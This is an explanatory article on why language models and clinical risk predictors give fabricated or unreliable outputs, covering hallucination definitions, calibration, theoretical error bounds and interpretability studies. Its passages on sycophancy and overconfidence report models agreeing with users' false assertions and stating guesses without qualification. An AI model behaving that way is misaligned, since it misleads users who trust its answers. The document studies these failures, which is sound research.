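# Why AI systems produce fabricated or unreliable outputs, and how these are detected

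## What counts as a fabricated or unreliable output

A fabricated output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is specific, plausible content that neither the system's data nor its input supports, such as a citation to an article that does not exist. Unreliable outputs include fabrications and any other answer, score or alert that a user would naturally trust more than they should. They occur in generative models, which produce text, images or sound, and in decision-support systems, which give a person a score, alert or recommendation about a case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information among the reliability failures of current systems, along with flawed code and misleading advice. It concludes that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes settings.

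In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

In the other case, *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis*, a study of intensive care patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, graded how ill they were with a modified SOFA score, which adds up points for trouble in six organ systems. The liver's points depend on a blood test for bilirubin, but only 63.4% of patients had a result on record. The researchers gave everyone else zero points for the liver, the same as for a normal result, and they warn that the scores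 probably understate how ill the patients were. This score was calculated for research, but live systems also encounter missing data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model that runs inside hospital record software and looks for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the field for oxygen delivery is empty, the model runs as if the patient were breathing room air.

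In both cases the system has to return something even though information is missing, and the result doesn't show the gap. A guessed date looks like any other date, and a total of six points looks the same whether or not anyone tested the liver. The birthday case is less excusable because a language model can return the words "I don't know", while a sum needs a number for every component.

The cases differ in how much evidence supports the filled-in value. Nothing supports 3 July, but an assumed test result can be well or badly founded, depending on why nobody ordered the test. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, an article on the reuse of laboratory data, describes three possibilities. If a doctor skips a test for inflammation because the patient has no fever, the missing value is most likely normal. If the doctor skips an antibody test for shingles because the rash is plain to see, the missing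 value is most likely abnormal. If the doctor skips a haemoglobin test that would serve to confirm anaemia, the missing value could be either. Assuming a normal result is therefore sensible for the inflammation test but not for the antibody test.

### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature affects which token is picked. Šekrst (2026) explains in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that a low temperature favours the most probable tokens and gives predictable text, while a high one lets less probable tokens through. If the text so far ends with "Kalai was born on", and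 many dates have similar small probabilities, repeated runs will give different dates. Unless a developer connects the model to a search tool, no step in this process looks anything up. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* likewise says that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. A model is a network of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights set the strengths of the connections between them. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After enough text, the model has picked up grammar, style and many facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion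 to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, stresses that none of the statements in this text are labeled true or false. The model is given only examples of fluent language, which matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or on automatic rewards, such as for code that passes its tests. Developers often use this stage to reduce false statements. This has partly worked, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) still describes confident falsehoods in state-of-the-art models.

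### How a predictor turns records into a risk

Most decision-support systems that score risk do something much simpler. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes and fit a formula that maps the recorded values to the outcome. Version 1 of the sepsis model from Epic, a large American maker of hospital record software, is a regression with fixed coefficients, according to Dutta and colleagues. A toy version with invented numbers shows how such a formula works. Take two inputs, heart rate and lactate, a substance that rises in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen:

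s = −6 + 0.03 × heart rate + 0.6 × lactate

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line converts any value of s into a probability between 0 and 1. For a patient with a heart rate of 100 and no lactate test, the software might fill in a normal lactate value of 1, which makes s −2.4 and the risk about 8%. If the patient's lactate is really 5, s would be 0 and the risk 50%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but nothing on the screen distinguishes this 8% from one based on a measured lactate value.

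Version 2 of the Epic model, which has the room-air rule, replaces the single formula with many small decision trees and adds up their outputs. It accepts blanks for other missing values. Every 15 minutes it gives each adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Fabrication, hallucination and what an output contradicts

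Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a generative model a hallucination. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Other definitions depend on whether the source material supports a response, rather than whether the response is true. One that Šekrst quotes counts any response that the source material cannot fully verify, even if part of it is factually correct. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses both criteria, including content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without reliable grounding.

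The choice of definition matters in borderline cases. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right birthday by luck, the date would still have been a fabrication, because no evidence made it more likely than the dates around it. A checker who looks only for false statements would miss this. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text makes a false statement without inventing anything, and a checker who looks only for unsupported statements can miss that error.

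Researchers also distinguish outputs that contradict the input from outputs that cannot be confirmed or refuted from the input. Suppose a model summarises an article which reports that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If the summary gives the year as 2021, the error can be found by checking the article alone, and it is usually called an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, the addition is extrinsic, even though it may be true. Šekrst takes both examples from an earlier survey by Ji and colleagues.

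The definitions of these labels vary between papers. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the prompt, such as a wrong count of the letter D in DEEPSEEK, and "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Their definition of "extrinsic" therefore excludes output that is true but unsupported. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, describe a parallel pair of terms that is easier to apply: faithfulness to a source that the user supplied, and factuality about the world. An output can meet one standard and fail the other, as when a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the article's errors.

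The word hallucination has many critics. It comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word anthropomorphises software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. In 2023 the journalist Benj Edwards proposed confabulation, after the memory disorder in which the brain fills a gap with no wish to deceive, and Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch argued for the same word in a medical journal that year. Confabulation describes the gap-filling better but still likens the model to a human mind, and Lamba and colleagues accept the parallel only as an analogy. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. They argue that a model produces true and false statements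 by the same process, so a word that marks only the false ones as malfunctions misdescribes what the system does. Hallucination remains in use mostly because it is already widely used, although a review cited by Müller and colleagues searched fourteen databases and found no consistent meaning. Fabrication can suggest intent in everyday English, but in the sense defined above it describes only the output and its lack of support.

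### Abstention, calibration and ranking

A system that lacks the information to answer a question can abstain, meaning it declines to answer. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and considers an error worse than an abstention. Saying "I don't know" and asking for more context both count as abstaining. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, each gave a different wrong expansion. Asking which field the user had in mind would have been a good reply.

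Predictors can abstain too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed the developer's advice and set aside scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, because such scores varied too much. A hospital that applied this rule at the bedside would sometimes get no score. Abstaining makes a predictor less useful, however, and one that always abstains is useless even though it makes no errors. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes software that calculated the risk of nausea after surgery while the patient was already under anaesthesia, when the doctor could no longer collect a missing answer. Without some substitute value, the doctor would have had no risk estimate when making the decision.

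When a system states a probability, the natural test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, of 100 patients with a stated risk of 70%, about 70 should turn out to have the condition. If only 40 do, the system overstates the risk.

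A single false prediction does not show that a probabilistic predictor is unreliable. Suppose a predictor gives 200 patients a 10% risk of sepsis and 20 of them develop it. The doctor of any one of those 20 will remember the prediction as falsely reassuring, but the forecast matched the outcome for the group. A handful of cases is also weak evidence. If ten patients each have a true risk of 70%, and their outcomes are independent, four or fewer will fall ill about one time in twenty by chance. With 100 such patients, a count of 40 or fewer would almost never happen.

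There are two exceptions. First, one contrary case can disprove a stated risk of exactly 0% or 100%, or a plain factual claim such as someone's birthday, because these leave no room for chance. Second, a single case can expose a bad input. If the 8% in the toy example rests on a lactate value that nobody measured, anyone who opens the record can see the weakness, whatever later happens to the patient.

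Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. If 3% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a program that gives every patient a 3% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. The usual measure of that ability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 80 and 40, and three without it score 50, 30 and 10. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in every pair except 40 and 50. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

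AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A predictor can therefore rank patients well even if its scores are badly wrong when read as percentages.

### Errors and lies

A false output is an error. It is also a lie only if the system represents the truth and states something else, and many philosophers would also require an intention to deceive. The three birthdays look like errors rather than lies. Repeated sampling from a spread-out probability distribution would produce three different dates in three attempts, and nothing suggests that the network encodes the right date.

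A false output alone cannot always show whether the model represented the correct answer, because that depends on its internal activity. Some cases come closer to a lie. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that post-training can induce sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. If a model gives the correct date in reply to a neutral question but endorses a wrong one when the user asserts it first, the correct date was evidently available to it. Whether that amounts to lying depends on how much weight one gives to intention, and Šekrst notes that AI hallucinations correspond, so far, to no known mental state or experience.

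Overstated confidence falls between an honest mistake and a lie. Müller and colleagues point to evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but add that these signals do not reach the user by themselves. A model may therefore state a date without qualification even when its internal support for that date is weak. This overstates how well founded the answer is, but the model is not hiding a true date, since it represents none.

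A risk score computed with an assumed test value is not a lie by the system either, because the formula contains no other value for that test. The people who chose the assumed value know about it and are responsible for disclosing it. The ketoacidosis study reports its assumption in the methods section, but a doctor who sees only a score on a screen does not get that information.

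## Why learning from text leads to false statements about rare facts

Pretraining fits a model to text, and a model that fits well will still make false statements about facts that the text rarely mentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of an invented post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because people often write that phrase. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole posts of this kind will produce mostly falsehoods, because its training text doesn't show who ate what on Tuesday.

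The argument assumes that the training text contains no false statements. Cleaning up a corpus therefore removes one source of error, but a model trained on it can still make false statements about rare facts.

### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues generalised the argument in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid statements with that of telling valid statements from invalid ones. They split all the plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For 1,000 people whose birthdays never appear in the training text, V contains 1,000 statements and E contains 364,000, assuming that each date can be written in only one way and nobody was born on 29 February.

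Now set up a classification test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E, and invalid otherwise. The theorem then says:

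generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the share of the model's output that is false. Classification error is the share of test items the rule gets wrong.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the rule can fail. One is to accept a false statement. False statements make up half of the test in equal shares, so each accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The rule accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

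The rule may also reject a valid statement. If 30% of real text falls below the threshold, the rule wrongly rejects all of those statements, which make up 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model also puts about 30% of its output below the threshold. Valid statements can make up only a little of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be false, so the rate of false output is again about twice the classification error.

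The term |V|/|E| is the small allowance for valid statements below the threshold. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The 1,000 unknown birthdays can be used to check the theorem. A model with no information about them spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 statements, which puts each one just below the threshold. The rule therefore rejects every statement, including the valid half of the test, so its classification error is 50%. No statements are above the threshold, so their share of both the model's output and real text is zero, which makes δ zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Counting directly gives 364/365, also 99.7%.

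Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. It minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text, so the loss is low when the model gives real text high probabilities. Suppose 70% of real text lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's output does. Raising all the probabilities above the threshold by a small common factor, then rescaling so that the total is 1, would reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has size δ, here 0.1. As long as δ is not zero, a simple adjustment of this kind improves the model, and training will tend to make it.

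Measurements on real models agree, although they use a different but related notion of calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues still cited that result in 2026.

The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time, so the theorem would apply equally to a system that produced whole documents at once. Writing word by word may add errors, and people often blame hallucination on it, because a model can begin a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully.

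### Facts that appear only once

To get a rate from the theorem, we need to know how much the training text leaves out. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, building on an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. If we remove one butterfly at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 include none of its species. The next butterfly caught is in much the same position relative to the first 100, so the chance that it belongs to a new species is also about 20%.

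The same reasoning applies to facts. The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data (Kalai and Vempala call such facts monofacts). If this rate is 20%, about 20% of the facts in new text from the same source will not appear in the training data.

On those facts a classifier can do no better than tossing a coin. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that the trained model cannot depend on answers it never saw, so one may as well imagine that the answers are drawn at random after training has finished. An error rate of one half on 20% of the facts gives a classification error of at least 10%, and doubling it returns the 20%. The full result holds with at least 99% probability for N training examples:

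fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 in the second term is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample. With 364 wrong dates per person and 20% singletons, the bound works out as follows:

| Training facts | Singleton rate | Wrong-answer term | Sampling term | Floor before subtracting δ |
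|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | about 8% |
| 1 billion | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 19% |

With only 100,000 facts, the sampling term is 33%, which makes the bound uninformative. Miscalibration lowers the bound by an equal amount, so a δ of 5 percentage points would reduce it to about 3% in the first row and 14% in the second.

For large corpora, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate, with a billion facts, is at most about 20%. It reproduces every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses the rest at random. Its fabrications are therefore about facts missing from the training data, and the number of facts seen once only indicates how many are missing.

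The constructed model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not fully solve the problem. The model abstains on each question as often as "I don't know" appears as the answer to it in the text. But people write "I don't know" when they lack a fact, which is weak evidence of whether the model lacks it.

The original 2024 bound did not cover questions or abstentions, and it is useful only when false statements far outnumber true ones. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. Each birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the bound subtracts 300/364, or 82%, which is more than a singleton rate of 20% and leaves a result below zero. The bound works better for posts about who ate what, where and why, which have far more false variants. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of such posts might appear only once, in which case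 a calibrated model would fabricate about half of the ones it writes.

The half and the 20% are illustrations, not measurements of a real corpus. More text would not necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data the share of items that occur exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows, and developers remove duplicates, which raises that share.

The bound assumes error-free text, one wording per fact, and users who ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The bound also assumes that answers are random and unrelated to one another, which can make it too high because real facts often come with clues. For example, a Finnish name makes a Finnish birthplace likely, and a model that uses such clues can do better than random guessing.

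The theory also classifies every response as right, wrong or an abstention, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. It does not cover mistakes that cannot be identified from the question and reply alone, such as a reply about mobile phones to someone who meant landlines.

### Poor models and copied errors

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, explains some patterns in what models get wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The rate explains invented citations less well. Authors list their publications on home pages, in CVs and in indexes, so most titles should appear several times, yet invented citations have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself could be the cause,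 since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text would.

A second cause of error is what statisticians call a poor model, one that cannot represent the facts well or has not fitted them well, even though the training data contains what is needed. The theorem covers this case too, because a model that classifies badly for any reason must also generate badly. An extreme example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same words with "He", it uses only "out of", so its prediction is the same whether the correct ending is "her mind" or "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

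Letter counting is a modern case. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, although the word has only one. Language models receive the word as a few tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to its letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3's error came from the model itself rather than from missing knowledge. Writing out intermediate steps would not help with an unpublished birthday, because the date cannot be worked out.

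A third cause is copying, in which a model repeats a misconception from its training text. The singleton bound does not cover this because it assumes that the text is free of errors. Unusual questions can also cause errors. Some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question rarely appears in that form in their training text.

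### Experiments with repeated facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records. As the share of training records seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than this share because miscalibration also rose.

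Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. In one run, 28% of the facts were singletons. For the last third of the training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its miscalibration rose. They attribute this to repetition making the model overconfident about what it has seen, so that it produces unfamiliar combinations less often. However, the repetition also caused the model's accuracy on direct questions to level off when it would otherwise have kept improving.

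The 40% figure is the best of the main results. Both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, did worse when the repetition came late. Early repetition helped them by only 8 to 10%, and repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Miscalibration lowers the minimum possible hallucination rate, but the actual rate may not fall. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and they tested only structured records and biographies. Even so, the results are a reason for developers to reconsider routinely removing duplicates from training data.

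Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, apply the same mathematics to scientific statements. Known chemistry, for example, makes some untested compounds far more plausible than others, but the original theory gives every unseen statement the same tiny chance of being true. Under that assumption, a model has practically no chance of discovering anything. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is 50%, a model that draws on the frontier can expect one discovery for each hallucination. If it is 10%, the model can expect one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

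In the main experiment, two open-weight models learned to propose chemical formulas from the November 2024 version of a materials database. They were then tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. A singleton here was a combination of elements that occurred once in the training set, which is a looser definition than a fact that occurs once. The models found more of the test formulas when the training set contained more singletons, and a parallel experiment with DNA sequences gave the same result. When one of the models was tested on held-out materials from the 2024 database, its discoveries and its hallucinations both increased with the singleton rate. Training on the same data three or five times increased miscalibration and flattened the trend.

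These experiments counted only an exact match as a discovery, so some of the "hallucinations" may be workable but unrecorded materials. The experiments still complicate the case for repetition, because a developer who suppresses everything unfamiliar in a model's output will lose good guesses along with bad ones.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Several papers say that language models will always hallucinate, but they differ in what they count as a hallucination and what they require of the model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computer program and the truth as a function that assigns a correct output to every input. Any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one counts as a hallucination. The paper shows that no such model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will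 sometimes be wrong.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the result by showing that a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every possible language model fail on infinitely many inputs. The standard proof of such a statement goes through all possible models in turn, returning to each one infinitely often, and chooses the acceptable answer to the next question so that the current model's answer is wrong. The proof applies to any architecture and any training data. But infinitely many inputs can still be a negligible share of what people ask, as the paper's title indicates. The argument also doesn't explain errors about birthdays, which are easy to compute once someone has written them down.

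A second line of theory concerns the trade-off between producing only valid output and covering the full range of it. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, an algorithm must produce a valid string that the opponent has not yet shown. They proved that if the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) explains that the algorithm may produce only a vanishing fraction of the language.

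Whether a model can avoid errors depends on how much of a language it must cover. Kalai and colleagues summarise a group of results, including *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), as showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones. Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that covers half of the language and eventually stops making mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent supplying the examples may present the rest first. Panigrahi and colleagues show that for some uncountable collections of languages, an algorithm can succeed only if it keeps making errors at a certain rate forever. These results all assume a worst-case opponent and unlimited time, so they don't give an error rate for a chatbot.

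The statistical bound is closer to practice, but it applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2024 that it should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep two of the original assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, even if it is uncalibrated and however large its training corpus is. A model can avoid hallucinating by producing only statements it has seen. It can also do so where the second assumption fails, as in arithmetic, where a rule determines which unseen statements are true.

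Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that fabrication is inevitable. Their system uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never fabricates. But it is badly calibrated as a model of text, because people write "I don't know" much less often. In a talk on their work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence largely to tests that reward guessing.

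The counterexample settles the question of principle, but such a system answers very little. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that in some fields no system can avoid false answers without also abstaining on some questions that have answers. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, for example, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others.

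A system could decide when to answer a question about someone's birthday, and when to abstain, by checking a list of the birthdays in its training text. A neural network keeps no such list, so whether it abstains depends on how well its internal activity separates the facts it has learned from those it has not.

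## How a model comes to answer when it recognises a name but lacks the fact

Several language models contain an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, which influences whether they answer a question or decline. The signal depends more on the name than on the requested fact, so a model may start answering a question about a well-known person without having the answer.

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues traced how models complete prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers gather information about Obama at the position of the name. In the middle layers, a mechanism called attention copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the upper layers extract the birthplace, Honolulu.

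### Directions for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity by adding together a few patterns, called directions, from a large set. Many of these directions represent something recognisable, such as a place or an expression of doubt.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (B stands for billions of weights). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the "known" direction was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine"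 and the "unknown" direction on an invented one, "Turquoise Submarine".

The signal is imperfect. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the main unknown direction was active for 53% to 76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the main known direction was active for 6% to 22%.

To test whether the directions affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the chat models' activity, a technique called steering. With the unknown direction added, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B, although in one example it caused Gemma to invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The effects were generally smaller in the two larger models.

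These experiments show that the direction can control refusals, but the added activity was about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so they do not show how much the direction controls refusals in ordinary use. A further test gives better evidence on this. It altered the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that no layer could produce the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply.

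The directions also affect recall. Attention from the end of the prompt to the name was stronger for known names, and adding the unknown direction weakened this attention, though the main unknown direction had little such effect in Gemma 2 9B.

### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model. They estimated how directions of this sort, which they call features, activate or suppress one another on a given prompt. One group of features promotes replies such as "I cannot find a definitive record" and appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression,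 so the model declines to answer. Without the chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The tracing suggests the following steps:

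1. The model recognises Karpathy's name, which activates several of the known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's name does.
2. Those features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, even though the model has no paper to offer.
3. The reply therefore begins "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", which has to continue with a title.
4. Karpathy's association with deep learning makes a famous deep-learning title a probable continuation.

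When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question. It normally declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous author, but invented a paper when the researchers activated those features. This causal evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. In another test, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

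### When the name supplies the wrong answer

A familiar name can also cause the error. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training text. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are by blocking attention from the name and checking how much the prediction changed. Of 8,787 wrong answers from Llama-3-8B, 1,406 (16%) depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. Among the most popular subjects, the share was about 29%.

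These errors follow nearly the same internal route as correct recall. Part of that similarity comes from the method, because Cheang and colleagues used attention to sort the errors. However, disrupting activity at the name or at the end of the prompt, which they did not use for sorting, also affected these errors and correct answers similarly. The same pattern appeared in Mistral-7B.

### Neurons linked to fabrication

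In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from as few neurons, the simple units of a network, as possible. They tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to distinguish right from wrong answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, drop correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons promote compliance with the user in general, and that inventing an answer is one form of compliance.

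A retest in September 2026 supports the prediction result more than the idea of dedicated neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) again predicted errors in two 4B models, in one case with nine neurons out of 348,160. But switching off those nine lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas removing "hallucination neurons" might be expected to raise it. In the other model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. Most of the selected neurons behaved much like others the method had not selected, and resampling the training data changed the selection. The neurons are better understood as markers of a widely distributed pattern than as its source.

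### How an early wrong word commits the rest

A model can correct an early wrong word later in its answer, but the most probable continuation usually fits the text so far, including the mistake.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. The model's state before it generates the first token is identical in all runs of a prompt, so the split must come from the random choice of tokens. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the correct and false runs had clearly diverged right after the first token.

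Akarlar then copied internal activity from one run into another. Activity from a false run made a correct run go wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while activity from a correct run corrected a false one in at most 33.3%. Rerunning the prompts without copying anything gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. Akarlar infers that the model falls into false answers easily and has difficulty leaving them. But the difference may have a simpler explanation. These prompts rarely produced correct answers anyway, so almost any disturbance might have made a correct run go wrong, and the control experiments tested only the correction of false runs. Each of the two peak rates also comes from only 24 trials.

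Errors can also spread from one claim to the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size. In the largest model, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. The smallest model's ratio could not be high, because 74% of its claims were unsupported even after a supported one.

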